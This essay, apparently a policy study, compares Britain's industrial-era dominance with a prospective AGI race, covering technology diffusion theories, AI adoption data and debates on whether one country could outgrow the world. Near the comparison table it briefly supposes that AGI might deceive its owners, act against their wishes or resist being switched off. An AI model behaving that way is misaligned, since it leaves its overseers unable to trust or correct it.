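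Industrialising first gave Britain a military advantage, which it used against China in the First Opium War (1839 to 1842). Chinese officials had confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, which British merchants were selling illegally, and Britain sent a fleet. One of its ships was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer built in Birkenhead for the East India Company. The *Nemesis* could sail in about six feet of water and move without wind, so it could go up rivers, attack forts from unexpected directions and tow sailing warships into position.

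In July 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi, cutting the route that carried grain to Beijing. China made peace the next month. In the Treaty of Nanjing it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. By Maddison's figures, China's economy had been about six times as large as Britain's in 1820.

The same technology was little help away from the water. Britain's industrial lead over Afghanistan was at least as large as its lead over China, but gunboats could not reach Afghanistan. In January 1842 a British force and its camp followers, about 16,000 people, retreated from Kabul, and nearly all of them died or were captured.

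Steamships also needed coal, and Britain owned harbours along the main sea routes where they could load it, including Gibraltar, Malta, Aden, Singapore and Hong Kong. Russia had no such chain when it sent its Baltic fleet some 18,000 nautical miles to fight Japan in 1904. Britain was Japan's ally and refused the fleet coal, so the Russians hired German supply ships and piled coal on the decks, and the crews spent much of the voyage shovelling it. Japan destroyed most of the fleet at Tsushima in May 1905. Coal was only part of the reason, because the Japanese were also better trained and better led, but Britain had made the voyage much harder without going to war.

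In the early 1890s British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. This gave British merchants faster news in peacetime and the government a weapon in war. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send many of its messages by radio or over other countries' lines, where the British could intercept them. In January 1917 the British read a telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The United States entered the war that April, partly because of the telegram.

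London's banks also gave Britain influence. A Brazilian merchant who sold coffee to Germany might well be paid with a sterling bill that a London bank had promised to honour. By 1914 British investors held roughly two-fifths of the world's foreign investment.

Egypt shows how finance could turn into political control. In 1875 its ruler, Ismail, was deep in debt and offered to sell his 44 percent stake in the Suez Canal. Within days the British government bought the stake with £4 million borrowed from the Rothschild bank in London. Egypt suspended payments on its debts the following year, and British and French officials took charge of its finances. When a nationalist movement challenged them, Britain occupied the country in 1882. Historians disagree about how much the creditors mattered to that decision compared with the canal, which was the short route to India.

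In an essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, trace British hegemony to coaling stations, waterways, cables and sterling. They think factories and territory mattered much less. They are right that Britain got a great deal of power from a few narrow channels that other countries had to use, but they separate these channels too sharply from the factories. British industry made the steamships and most of the cable, and exports of British coal and cloth helped make London the centre for settling international payments.

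### Did other countries follow Britain's rules?

In the late eighteenth century British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and British governments then spent sixty years making others stop. They paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties that let the Royal Navy search their ships, and they set up joint courts to judge captured vessels. Brazil promised to end its trade and did not, so in 1850 the navy sailed into Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban within months.

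The suppression of the Atlantic slave trade is the best example of Britain using its power to impose a rule that it did not profit from. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put the cost at nearly 2 percent of national income a year. Even with the world's dominant navy, Britain took until the 1860s to end the trade, and slavers carried roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after Britain banned its own trade in 1807. Until 1862, when it was fighting a civil war over slavery, the United States refused to let the British search its ships, so other slavers flew the American flag for protection.

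Britain treated strong and weak countries differently on trade. It opened its market to foreign grain in 1846 without asking for anything in return, and in 1860 it signed a treaty with France that cut tariffs on both sides. Each country promised to give the other any better terms it later gave a third country. France then made similar treaties across Europe, and tariffs fell for almost twenty years. Germany raised its tariffs again in 1879, and France followed in 1892. The United States kept high tariffs throughout, and Britain could not make it lower them.

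Weaker countries had no such choice. After the Opium War, Britain and other powers held China's import duties to about 5 percent. Siam, which had seen what happened to China, accepted a limit of 3 percent in 1855. John Ikenberry argues that lasting orders rest on consent. This fits the European treaties only loosely, since governments that had consented to lower tariffs also withdrew. But the rules Britain imposed by force left deep resentment, and China's governments still describe the treaties forced on the country as the start of a "century of humiliation".

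Other countries adopted some British practices without any pressure from Britain. Britain had in effect tied its money to gold since the early eighteenth century and made this law in 1816, but most of Europe kept silver, or both silver and gold, for another half-century. Germany switched to gold after defeating France in 1871, and within a decade most of its trading partners had done the same, though no treaty required it. Being on gold made it easier to trade with London and borrow there, and each country that switched gave others another reason to do so. Britain's example clearly mattered, but Germany's decision had more influence on when the others switched.

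The Greenwich meridian is a similar case. In October 1884, 25 countries met in Washington to choose a common line from which to measure longitude. About 72 percent of the world's shipping, by tonnage, already used charts based on Greenwich, so choosing it would force the fewest sailors to change. The vote was 22 to 1, with France and Brazil abstaining, and French law kept to Paris time until 1911. The White House similarly hopes that having the largest AI ecosystem will make its standard win because most people already use it. But the location of the meridian mattered little to other countries, so they gave up little by agreeing.

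Britain's dominance of telegraphy did not guarantee it a say in the international rules. In 1865 twenty states, nearly all of them European, founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris. They did not invite Britain, because private companies ran its telegraphs and the members were governments with their own networks. The Union adopted Morse code as the international standard and settled how members would share charges for cross-border messages. Britain took over its inland telegraph companies in 1870 and joined the Union in 1871. Its neighbours could write the founding rules without it because most of Europe's traffic went overland, on wires they controlled.

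### How the lead ended

For more than a century Britain tried to keep its technology at home. A law of 1718 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and later laws banned the export of textile machines and many tools. These laws only partly worked, because skilled workers who left took much of the knowledge with them. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his son's works near Liège became one of the largest in Europe.

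In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard that workers were emigrating despite the ban, that smugglers were shipping machines out in pieces and that British machine makers were losing orders. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year. It allowed some machine exports under licence and abolished the remaining export ban in 1843, over the objections of textile manufacturers who did not want to equip their competitors.

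It is hard to judge how much the bans delayed other countries. Britain's share of world manufacturing went on rising for almost forty years after the last of them ended, so losing exclusive control of the machines did not quickly end its lead. Britain had more skilled mechanics, more capital and cheaper coal than the countries buying the machines.

Broadberry thinks other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain after 1870 because they could adopt methods Britain had already tried. He thinks accounts of Britain's decline put too much weight on factories. The United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming, where they produced relatively little, and by improving services. British firms also faced less competition than before and responded more slowly to new technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how widely each country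 used new technology than on who invented it.

Population mattered as well. By 1913 the United States had about twice as many people as Britain, so matching British income per head was enough to give it twice the output. A small country can lead while few others have its technology, but it will struggle to stay ahead once a much larger country is equally productive. The United States should be less vulnerable to this than Britain was, since it is already large, but China has about four times as many people.

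In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose turbine engines and ten heavy guns made it faster and more powerful than any other battleship. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt say that the ship made Britain's own fleet obsolete and almost immediately let Germany compete on equal terms. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, a period in which the government also began paying old-age pensions.

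Launching HMS Dreadnought did Britain less damage than critics claim. The United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns, so Britain's old fleet would probably have lost its value within a few years anyway. By August 1914 Britain had roughly 20 of the new battleships to Germany's 13, and the German navy never won control of the North Sea. Being first with the new design helped Britain stay ahead, but it still had to pay for a new fleet to replace the old one.

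The two world wars did far more harm. By 1945 government debt was about 249 percent of GDP, and according to Huxiu's translation, Britain sold imperial assets to meet the bill. Debt alone does not explain the harm, because Britain had owed about twice its annual output after the Napoleonic Wars and then enjoyed its strongest century. But in 1815 it owed the money mostly to its own citizens, whereas in 1945 it owed huge sums abroad and needed a new loan from the United States, whose economy was by then several times larger.

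By 1956 the United States could coerce Britain as Britain had once coerced Egypt. When British and French troops invaded Egypt that year to retake the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound until they withdrew, and Britain gave in. The Americans had by then been ahead in manufacturing for more than half a century, but they took up leadership of the world only after two world wars had exhausted the other great powers.

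### What historians dispute

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the book from which the Council took its title, Kenneth Pomeranz argues that Britain's inventions were not enough to cause its lead, although the case for an AI race usually assumes they were. He compares England with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, and finds similar living standards, markets and farming methods until at least 1750. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England overcame the shortage because it had coal close to its industries and could import goods that took a lot of land to produce from the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar. Pomeranz calculates that Britain would have needed about 23 million more acres of pasture to replace its cotton imports with home-grown wool in 1830.

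Critics think the gap opened earlier. Two independent teams, whose work Bolt and van Zanden used, estimate that China's income per head fell by about a third during the eighteenth century, before most of Britain's factories existed. This weakens Pomeranz's dating but doesn't settle the argument, because he compared England with China's richest region, while the estimates cover the whole country.

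Robert Allen agrees with Pomeranz about coal but adds high wages to the explanation. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so it paid to build machines that burned coal and saved labour. The same machines would have lost money in France or India, so people there had less reason to invent them. The wage evidence is disputed. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers took home 20 to 30 percent less than the standard figures, because contractors kept part of the money.

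Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas, particularly an Enlightenment culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasise the settlement after the revolution of 1688, which limited the king's power to seize property or default on loans. The Dutch had comparable limits on their rulers but did not industrialise first, so secure property can be only part of the answer. Broadberry combines several of these explanations, arguing that innovators responded to British wages and fuel prices in a society shaped by the Enlightenment, and that institutions made this possible.

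Historians have argued about empire's role since Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped to pay for British industry. Patrick O'Brien replied in 1982 that trade with the colonies and other poor regions was too small to have made much difference to Europe's growth. More recently, Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that wealth from slavery had made Britain's income about 3.5 percent higher by the 1830s. The gain was equivalent to perhaps a decade of growth at the time, and it went disproportionately to places that then built factories. This effect is substantial but much too small to explain all of Britain's lead.

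These disagreements matter for AI because they imply different things about what a country needs besides the invention. If Pomeranz and Allen are right about coal, Britain's machines were valuable largely because Britain had the fuel to run them. In that case, a country that reached AGI without enough chips and electricity might gain much less than one that copied the system and had plenty of both. If Mokyr is right, the openness that helped Britain invent the machines also made it hard to stop others from learning how to build them.

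## Was it invention or wide use that made Britain lead, and does that carry over to AGI?

British inventors could not keep their machines to themselves for long, so inventing them may not be what put Britain ahead. Political scientists have two competing explanations of how new technology lifts one country above the rest. Under the leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating the new, fast-growing industries of its day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had historically become hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Cotton is the usual example for Britain. Most people who talk of a race to AGI assume something similar.

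Jeffrey Ding disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, a process economists call "diffusion", whether or not it invented the technology. Electricity is the standard example. It kept improving and most industries could use it, but they had to make further inventions of their own before they gained much from it.

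The theories lead to different predictions, so history can help decide between them. If invention matters most, the leader should gain most in the early years, while others are still learning to copy, and a few industries should account for most of its growth. It should also owe its success to brilliant inventors and research centres. If Ding is right, the gains should come decades after the invention and appear in many industries at once. The leader should have many ordinary engineers and mechanics, and schools that continue to train them. Ding calls those schools "skill infrastructure" and considers them the main reason some countries adopt new technology faster than others.

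### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tested these predictions on Britain's rise from 1780 to 1840, America's overtaking of Britain from 1870 to 1914, and Japan's challenge to the United States from 1960 to 2000. The Japanese case is especially useful because Japan failed to overtake the United States, and almost any theory can be made to fit a set of cases that includes only successes.

British cotton production surged after the arrival of the spinning jenny and the water frame, both patented by 1770. But *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, attributes only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial output and income per head to textiles. National productivity did not rise steeply until decades after the inventions. Ding gives more credit to iron. Cheaper iron and better metalworking let British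 firms build machines for one trade after another over a long period.

Britain's rivals at this stage, France and the Netherlands, also had plenty of clever people. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said that Britain's advantage lay less in inventors like James Watt than in the average technical skill of its machinists and early mechanical engineers. Many of them learned at evening lectures held by mechanics' institutes.

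Economic historians have long argued about how broad Britain's growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that productivity rose quickly in only a few industries, such as cotton, and hardly at all in much of the rest of the economy. Peter Temin replied in 1997 that Britain exported a wide range of other manufactures, which it could not have done if productivity in those industries had not grown. Ding's argument depends on something close to Temin's view being right, at least by the 1830s.

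The United States overtook Britain in productivity, and Ding attributes this to interchangeable parts. American factories used machine tools to make components so alike that any one would fit, first in a few products and then in sewing machines, bicycles and much else. The land-grant universities, which Congress had endowed with public land, trained practical mechanical engineers all over the country. Supporters of the leading-sector theory credit steel, cars and chemicals instead, but Germany led the world in chemicals and had better research laboratories than the United States.

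The timing and breadth fit Ding's theory, but Broadberry's emphasis on farming and services is a problem for it, because machine tools can explain only part of the American gains in those sectors.

By the 1980s Japanese companies had won large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would turn its economic strength into military power, and in one poll more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Under the leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead its productivity reached about 90 percent of the American level and stalled in the 1990s. Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers far more widely, because many American universities trained software engineers while Japan concentrated on a few centres of excellence.

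Japan's failure is good evidence that dominating new industries is not enough, but weaker evidence that computers were the deciding factor, because Japanese share and land prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy mattered too.

Ding then tested part of the theory statistically on a larger group of countries, and found that those with a broader base of software-engineering education tended to use computers more widely. This result makes it less likely that his three cases were a coincidence, but it doesn't show that wider adoption leads to leadership of the world economy. Computer use may also partly explain the broader education, since universities train more software engineers where employers already have computers.

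### What the reviewers objected to

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accepted that earlier scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objected to Ding's alternative.

Drezner's main complaint was that historians can agree in hindsight that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but a government has to decide what to back before anyone knows. If green energy turned out to have more uses than AI, a country that had trained a generation of AI engineers would have trained them in the wrong field. Ding answered that researchers can make a reasonable guess early on. Sergio Petralia, for example, looks at patents that mention a technology and counts how many different fields they come from.

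Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify beforehand which schools and training systems would work, instead of inferring it from which countries succeeded. Ding conceded that he had not. He said the form of these institutions kept changing, from evening lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another, although their purpose stayed the same. This is a weakness, because a theory that identifies good institutions by their results is hard to prove wrong.

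David Kang thought Japan had been too small to match the American economy. He compared 130 million Japanese with 350 million Americans in the 1990s. The United States actually had about 250 million people in 1990, but Japan would still have needed roughly twice the American income per head. China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of American income per head. Ding replied that a great power needs an economy that is both large and efficient, and that Japan had come close on both counts. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent, whereas China's output is now around 65 percent. An unusually strong yen inflated the 71 percent, so Ding's reply only partly answers Kang's objection.

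Wei and Solingen raised the objection that matters most for the argument about AGI, which is that the countries best at spreading technology do not all become hegemons. Ding does not claim that they do. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book was never meant to fully explain why Britain became a great power. In it, he asks how technology could have made Britain the most productive economy, if technology was what drove its rise. He does think that economic strength is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds. But Britain had a dominant navy before it had many factories, so the conversion was never automatic, and power did not come only from industry.

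### Does AGI need decades to spread?

Ding concludes from this history that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, because more Americans have the skills to apply it. He also thinks the US government worries too much about keeping breakthroughs secret and should instead train AI engineers at community colleges, give small businesses access to compute and keep welcoming Chinese students.

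He argues that China is much better at inventing technology than at using it widely. His favourite example is cloud computing. China has giants such as Alibaba, but the adoption rate among its businesses is only half that of American ones. Other technologies point the opposite way. China installs about half of the world's new industrial robots, for instance, so its weakness seems to lie more in business software than in technology generally.

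Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 rest on nearly the opposite view, that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if its models were about as good. Anthropic also argued that a government with a model that improved targeting, say, could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding replied about two weeks later in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In his research, more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies had taken decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and supply, and less through new weapons.

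Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" was the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the time they need to develop and test new equipment. Ding thinks people exaggerate how much AI the drones in that war use. The two sides are also measuring different things. An army might well load better software onto its existing drones within weeks, but it would need much longer to reorganise itself around AI.

The disagreement matters for export controls on chips. If AI changes the balance of power within two years, denying China chips during that time could be decisive. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may give it a reason to do so.

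Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories. In an older factory, one central steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building. Power companies also had to build generating stations first. People also had reasons to resist new methods. The historian Elting Morison described how ironmakers in 1857 could have switched to steel but hesitated, because the switch threatened the skills, habits and ranks their working lives depended on.

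AGI could remove much of this delay by adapting new technology to each business itself. A hospital that wanted to change how it schedules operations would not have to find scarce engineers, because the AI could study the old system, write the new software and train the staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and can copy itself. If so, the broad base of human skill central to Ding's theory would matter much less, because a country with few engineers but plenty of compute could run as many artificial ones as it needed.

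Ding accepts that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. But he points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code the AI had produced. Their jobs also changed, from writing programs to designing the conditions in which AI agents could write them well. Ding asks how long such changes would take throughout an economy or an army.

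The experiment supports Ding's critics at least as much. The product got built, and the team later gave much of the cleaning to AI as well, so AI did help with its own adoption. One reader of the newsletter, who admired the book, complained that apart from a single sentence Ding had dismissed the possibility of rapid self-improvement. That is a fair criticism, because we can infer little about a technology that can do the adapting itself from how long people took to adapt to electricity.

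Some delays would remain however capable the AI was, because somebody would still have to build power stations, and regulators would still have to approve new drugs and aircraft. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding for ChinaTalk, said that investors today are quick to finance new technology, which should speed adoption, but he feared that voters and industries might block changes that came too fast. AGI would probably spread through computer work within a few years, and much more slowly through factories, hospitals and armies.

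### How fast is AI spreading so far?

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023. It estimated that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes a longer comparison, counting from the first usable version of each technology. For AI that was GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in 2019. Five to six years later, 39 to 45 percent of American adults were using generative AI. The internet reached a similar share of households in five years. Personal computers took 22 years and electricity took 26, although wiring a house is much harder than trying a free chatbot on a phone. Counting from the original breakthroughs instead would give about 12 years for AI, 28 for personal computers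 and 40 for electricity, so the ranking does not change.

AI use differs greatly between countries. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), estimates based largely on data from Windows computers put it above 50 percent of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and below 10 percent in many poorer countries. Neither Singapore nor the Emirates builds the leading frontier models, so a country can use AI widely without having invented it. But both are far too small to lead the world, however well they use it.

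Some evidence on China also comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which examined programs posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 percent of the American code, compared with 12 to 24 percent in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. This fits Ding's view that China adopts technology less widely than the United States, although Chinese developers could not officially use ChatGPT and often post their code elsewhere. Indian developers had full access and fell in the same range, so the Chinese figure does not suggest a problem peculiar to China.

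Wide use has not yet led to a comparable rise in output. In a survey of South Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that AI saved its users 3.8 percent of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Korean workers used AI about twice as much as Americans did, but they mostly used the time saved to make their day easier rather than to produce more. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that companies are adopting AI more slowly than their workers are, as happened with electricity and personal computers.

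So far, AI use has spread quickly and economic change has followed slowly, much as Ding would expect. But these figures mostly describe AI that helps a person with parts of a job. The Korean result is a poor guide to AGI's effects because, if an AI did the whole job, there would be no worker to take the saved time as rest, and the gain would go straight to the employer.

### Where the British comparison holds and where it breaks

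| | Industrial Britain | AGI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Machinery eventually changed most industries. | AGI could do most cognitive work. | Yes |
| Physical needs | Machines ran on coal, which Britain mined at home. | AGI needs electricity and chips, and no country makes the chips alone. | Partly |
| Length of the lead | Britain stayed ahead for several decades. | Chinese models trail American ones by months. | No, unless AI greatly speeds up its own improvement |
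| Ease of copying | Skilled emigrants could rebuild the machines, but new factories took years. | Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few can make the chips. | Partly |
| Near rivals | Britain had no industrial equal for most of the period. | Several American companies are close together, with Chinese ones not far behind. | No |
| Ownership | Thousands of mostly small private firms owned the machines. | A few very large private companies own the best models. | Partly |
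| Independence | Machines needed people to run them. | AGI might act on its own, even against its owner's wishes. | No |

A short lead and easy copying both favour Ding's theory over the leading-sector theory. If several countries have similarly good models, the one that uses them best will gain most. But Ding's theory assumes that a country can get the technology. British mill owners could not hide their machines from their workers, but an AI company can sell answers over the internet without giving anyone the model, or keep its best model for its own staff. Invention would matter much more if the first company with AGI, or its government, decided not to share it.

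Private companies sell AI across borders, which makes it harder to treat the technology as belonging to one country. Ding notes in ChinAI that Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered its subscribers a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. American companies also sell AI to businesses in Europe and Japan, which could gain as much from it as American businesses do. British firms sold machines abroad too, once the law allowed it, but a Belgian mill that had bought a British spinning machine could keep using it, whereas an AI company can cut off a foreign customer overnight.

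AGI could also make a small population less of a handicap than it was for Britain. If AI can do the work of people, the size of a country's workforce depends less on how many citizens it has and more on how many chips it can run. A small, rich country could then stay ahead for longer than Britain did, and China's larger population would count for less.

Britain's steam engines broke down and sometimes exploded, but they could not deceive their owners or resist being switched off, as AGI might. Wide use, which Ding considers the source of national strength, would make such failures more dangerous. A country that had put an unreliable AGI in charge of its banks, power grid and weapons would have far more to lose than one that had kept it in a laboratory.

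## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country with AGI might come to dominate the others without attacking or threatening them, if its economy grew until theirs were tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, argues this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-organised effort to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the article speculative and does not consider what rivals' armed forces might do in the meantime.

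### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times British output, and if both doubled every 30 years, American output would still be about eight times as large a century from now.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all physical and mental work. A rich country can build more factories today, but it can't produce the workers to staff them. With AGI, it could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, then spend the additional output on more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, so a large economy would grow faster than a small one.

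A simple equation with this property makes the yearly increase in output, *Y*, proportional to the square of output:

- d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*²
- *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The second line is the solution to the first. *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *kY*, so it doubles when output doubles. Output becomes infinite when *kY*₀*t* reaches 1, which is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can only describe growth until the economy hits some physical limit.

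Suppose a leader produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, produces 40. If *k* is 1/1800, the leader starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year and the rest at 2.2 percent.

| Year | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 71% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world stays 15 years behind throughout. It reaches 60 units, where the leader began, in year 15 and follows the same path from there. As growth speeds up, the same 15-year lag creates a larger gap in relative output. Davidson makes this point in a footnote with slightly different numbers. An economy 50 percent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 percent. If output eventually doubled every two years, those 14 years would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as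 large.

If the country with the best AI instead starts with 40 units and everyone else with 60, the rest of the world has 98 percent of the total after 29.7 years. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so its share would fall even faster, to below 1 percent within 24 years.

A country needs more than half of the world economy to outgrow the rest because other countries can trade with one another. Trade lets them share inputs and inventions, so as a group they grow like one large economy. For example, a country with an economy of 40 units would outgrow three countries with 20 units each if those three didn't trade, but if they did, they would grow like an economy of 60 units and outgrow the larger country.

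In Davidson's equation, unlike in Sytsma's model, all countries get the same AI at the same time, and only the size of their economies matters. Reaching AGI first would help a country outgrow the rest of the world only if the head start raised its share of world output above half before other countries caught up.

### Could the United States get past half?

Davidson thinks it plausible that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and he cites Britain as evidence. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and he projects that a similar eightfold rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. He explains in a footnote that he multiplied American output relative to everyone else's, rather than the country's 25 percent share of world output. The United States produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere, and eight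 units for every three would be 73 percent of the total. China, with one unit for every four elsewhere, would reach 67 percent.

Davidson's calculation is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. Most of the four centuries it covers had passed before Britain had many factories. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's output rose a little more than threefold relative to the rest of the world's between 1700 and 1870. An equal rise would take the United States to about 53 percent of world output. Between 1820 and 1870, when steam power was spreading, Britain's ratio nearly doubled. The same gain would take the United States to only 38 percent, well short of the share it needs.

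Allies might make up the difference. Davidson adds the European Union (15 percent), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) to America's 25, and says this bloc already has more than half of world output. The rounded figures add up to 50.5 percent, or 35.5 without the European Union. They also use market exchange rates. If they are adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the bloc's share falls well below half and China's economy is larger than America's.

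A bloc with more than half of world output could refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them, which would strengthen its position in any negotiation. But no country or likely bloc makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing circuits before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept that, because an economy doubling every year or faster would soon make up the loss. The leader would more probably reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

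His example works because both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose instead that the United States had 55 percent of world output, and that a break cut its output by two-thirds and everyone else's by half. Its share would fall to 45 percent, and it would be on course to lose. Unequal losses are a serious possibility because the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its chips.

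### Could the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds copying by other countries the most convincing objection to his argument, and the one he is least sure how to answer. The need for trade raises the share a country must start with, and the lack of self-sufficiency adds a cost, but copying can shrink a lead of any size. Followers can adopt methods the leader has already tried, as Britain's rivals did. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

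AI has been easy to copy so far. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay for access to a model can also distil it by training another model on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot or phone can take it apart to learn how it works.

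AGI would supply mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, and most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build better robots with their existing machines. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The robots, and the next generation of robots they built, would also be in Germany. A government could try to prevent this, but it would have to stop its own companies from making money on such deals.

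Banning such sales would make Americans poorer, at least at first, to make other countries even poorer. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to fellow democracies, but he thinks a small group that had seized power might. He also thinks the United States and its allies might do it to authoritarian countries by building on existing controls on chip exports.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Davidson in an online exchange that copying would become much harder once AI did the research. People who work at AI companies today can change jobs, gossip or spy. If AI systems in a data centre did their work, hardly anyone would know a secret worth stealing, and no foreign agent could get hired. Better AI would also help the leader keep hackers out. If the leader invented things 100 times faster than people do, foreign engineers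 would still need months or years to work out how to make a product, by which time it would be obsolete.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up working from a finished product at least as much as inventing one. He also thought spies mattered less than products and publications. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be too weak to help. Davidson largely accepted this for a very fast intelligence explosion, in which he thought a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

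They could not settle what would happen next. AI would eventually run out of ways to improve its own software, and the followers would then catch up, at least in software. Davidson expects that factories and robots would still need years to multiply, which would give other countries time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful machinery by then. He thinks even a small country with a six-month head start could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

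Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree largely about how quickly robots could build more robots, and neither has much evidence. Davidson estimates that just after AGI the stock of machines would double in about a year, whereas Kokotajlo's scenario needs it to double in a few months. Kokotajlo is probably right that there would be fewer leaks. But a leader that wants machines from ASML would still have to offer something in return, and ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The leader might avoid this by sabotaging its rivals' AI for years, which Davidson considers Kokotajlo's best argument. But sabotage would be an act of aggression, which outgrowing the world was supposed to make unnecessary.

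### Would a winning bloc hold together?

If 51 of 100 equally rich people can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that groups often take such risks, as people who stage coups do, and that AI might help members make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on the replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government can stop half of its economy from splitting off.

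The reply about governments is sound, but it applies only to a country that produces more than half of world output by itself. The bloc Davidson describes would lose its majority if the European Union left, or even if Australia did. The other members would have good reason to keep copying American technology in case the United States turned on them.

A company would find it easier than a country to keep secrets and refuse trades that helped its rivals. Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital, such as machinery and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of this capital and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its holdings every month to reach $512 trillion before rivals caught up. He thinks this is unlikely but possible. The company's government would have strong reasons to step in long before then.

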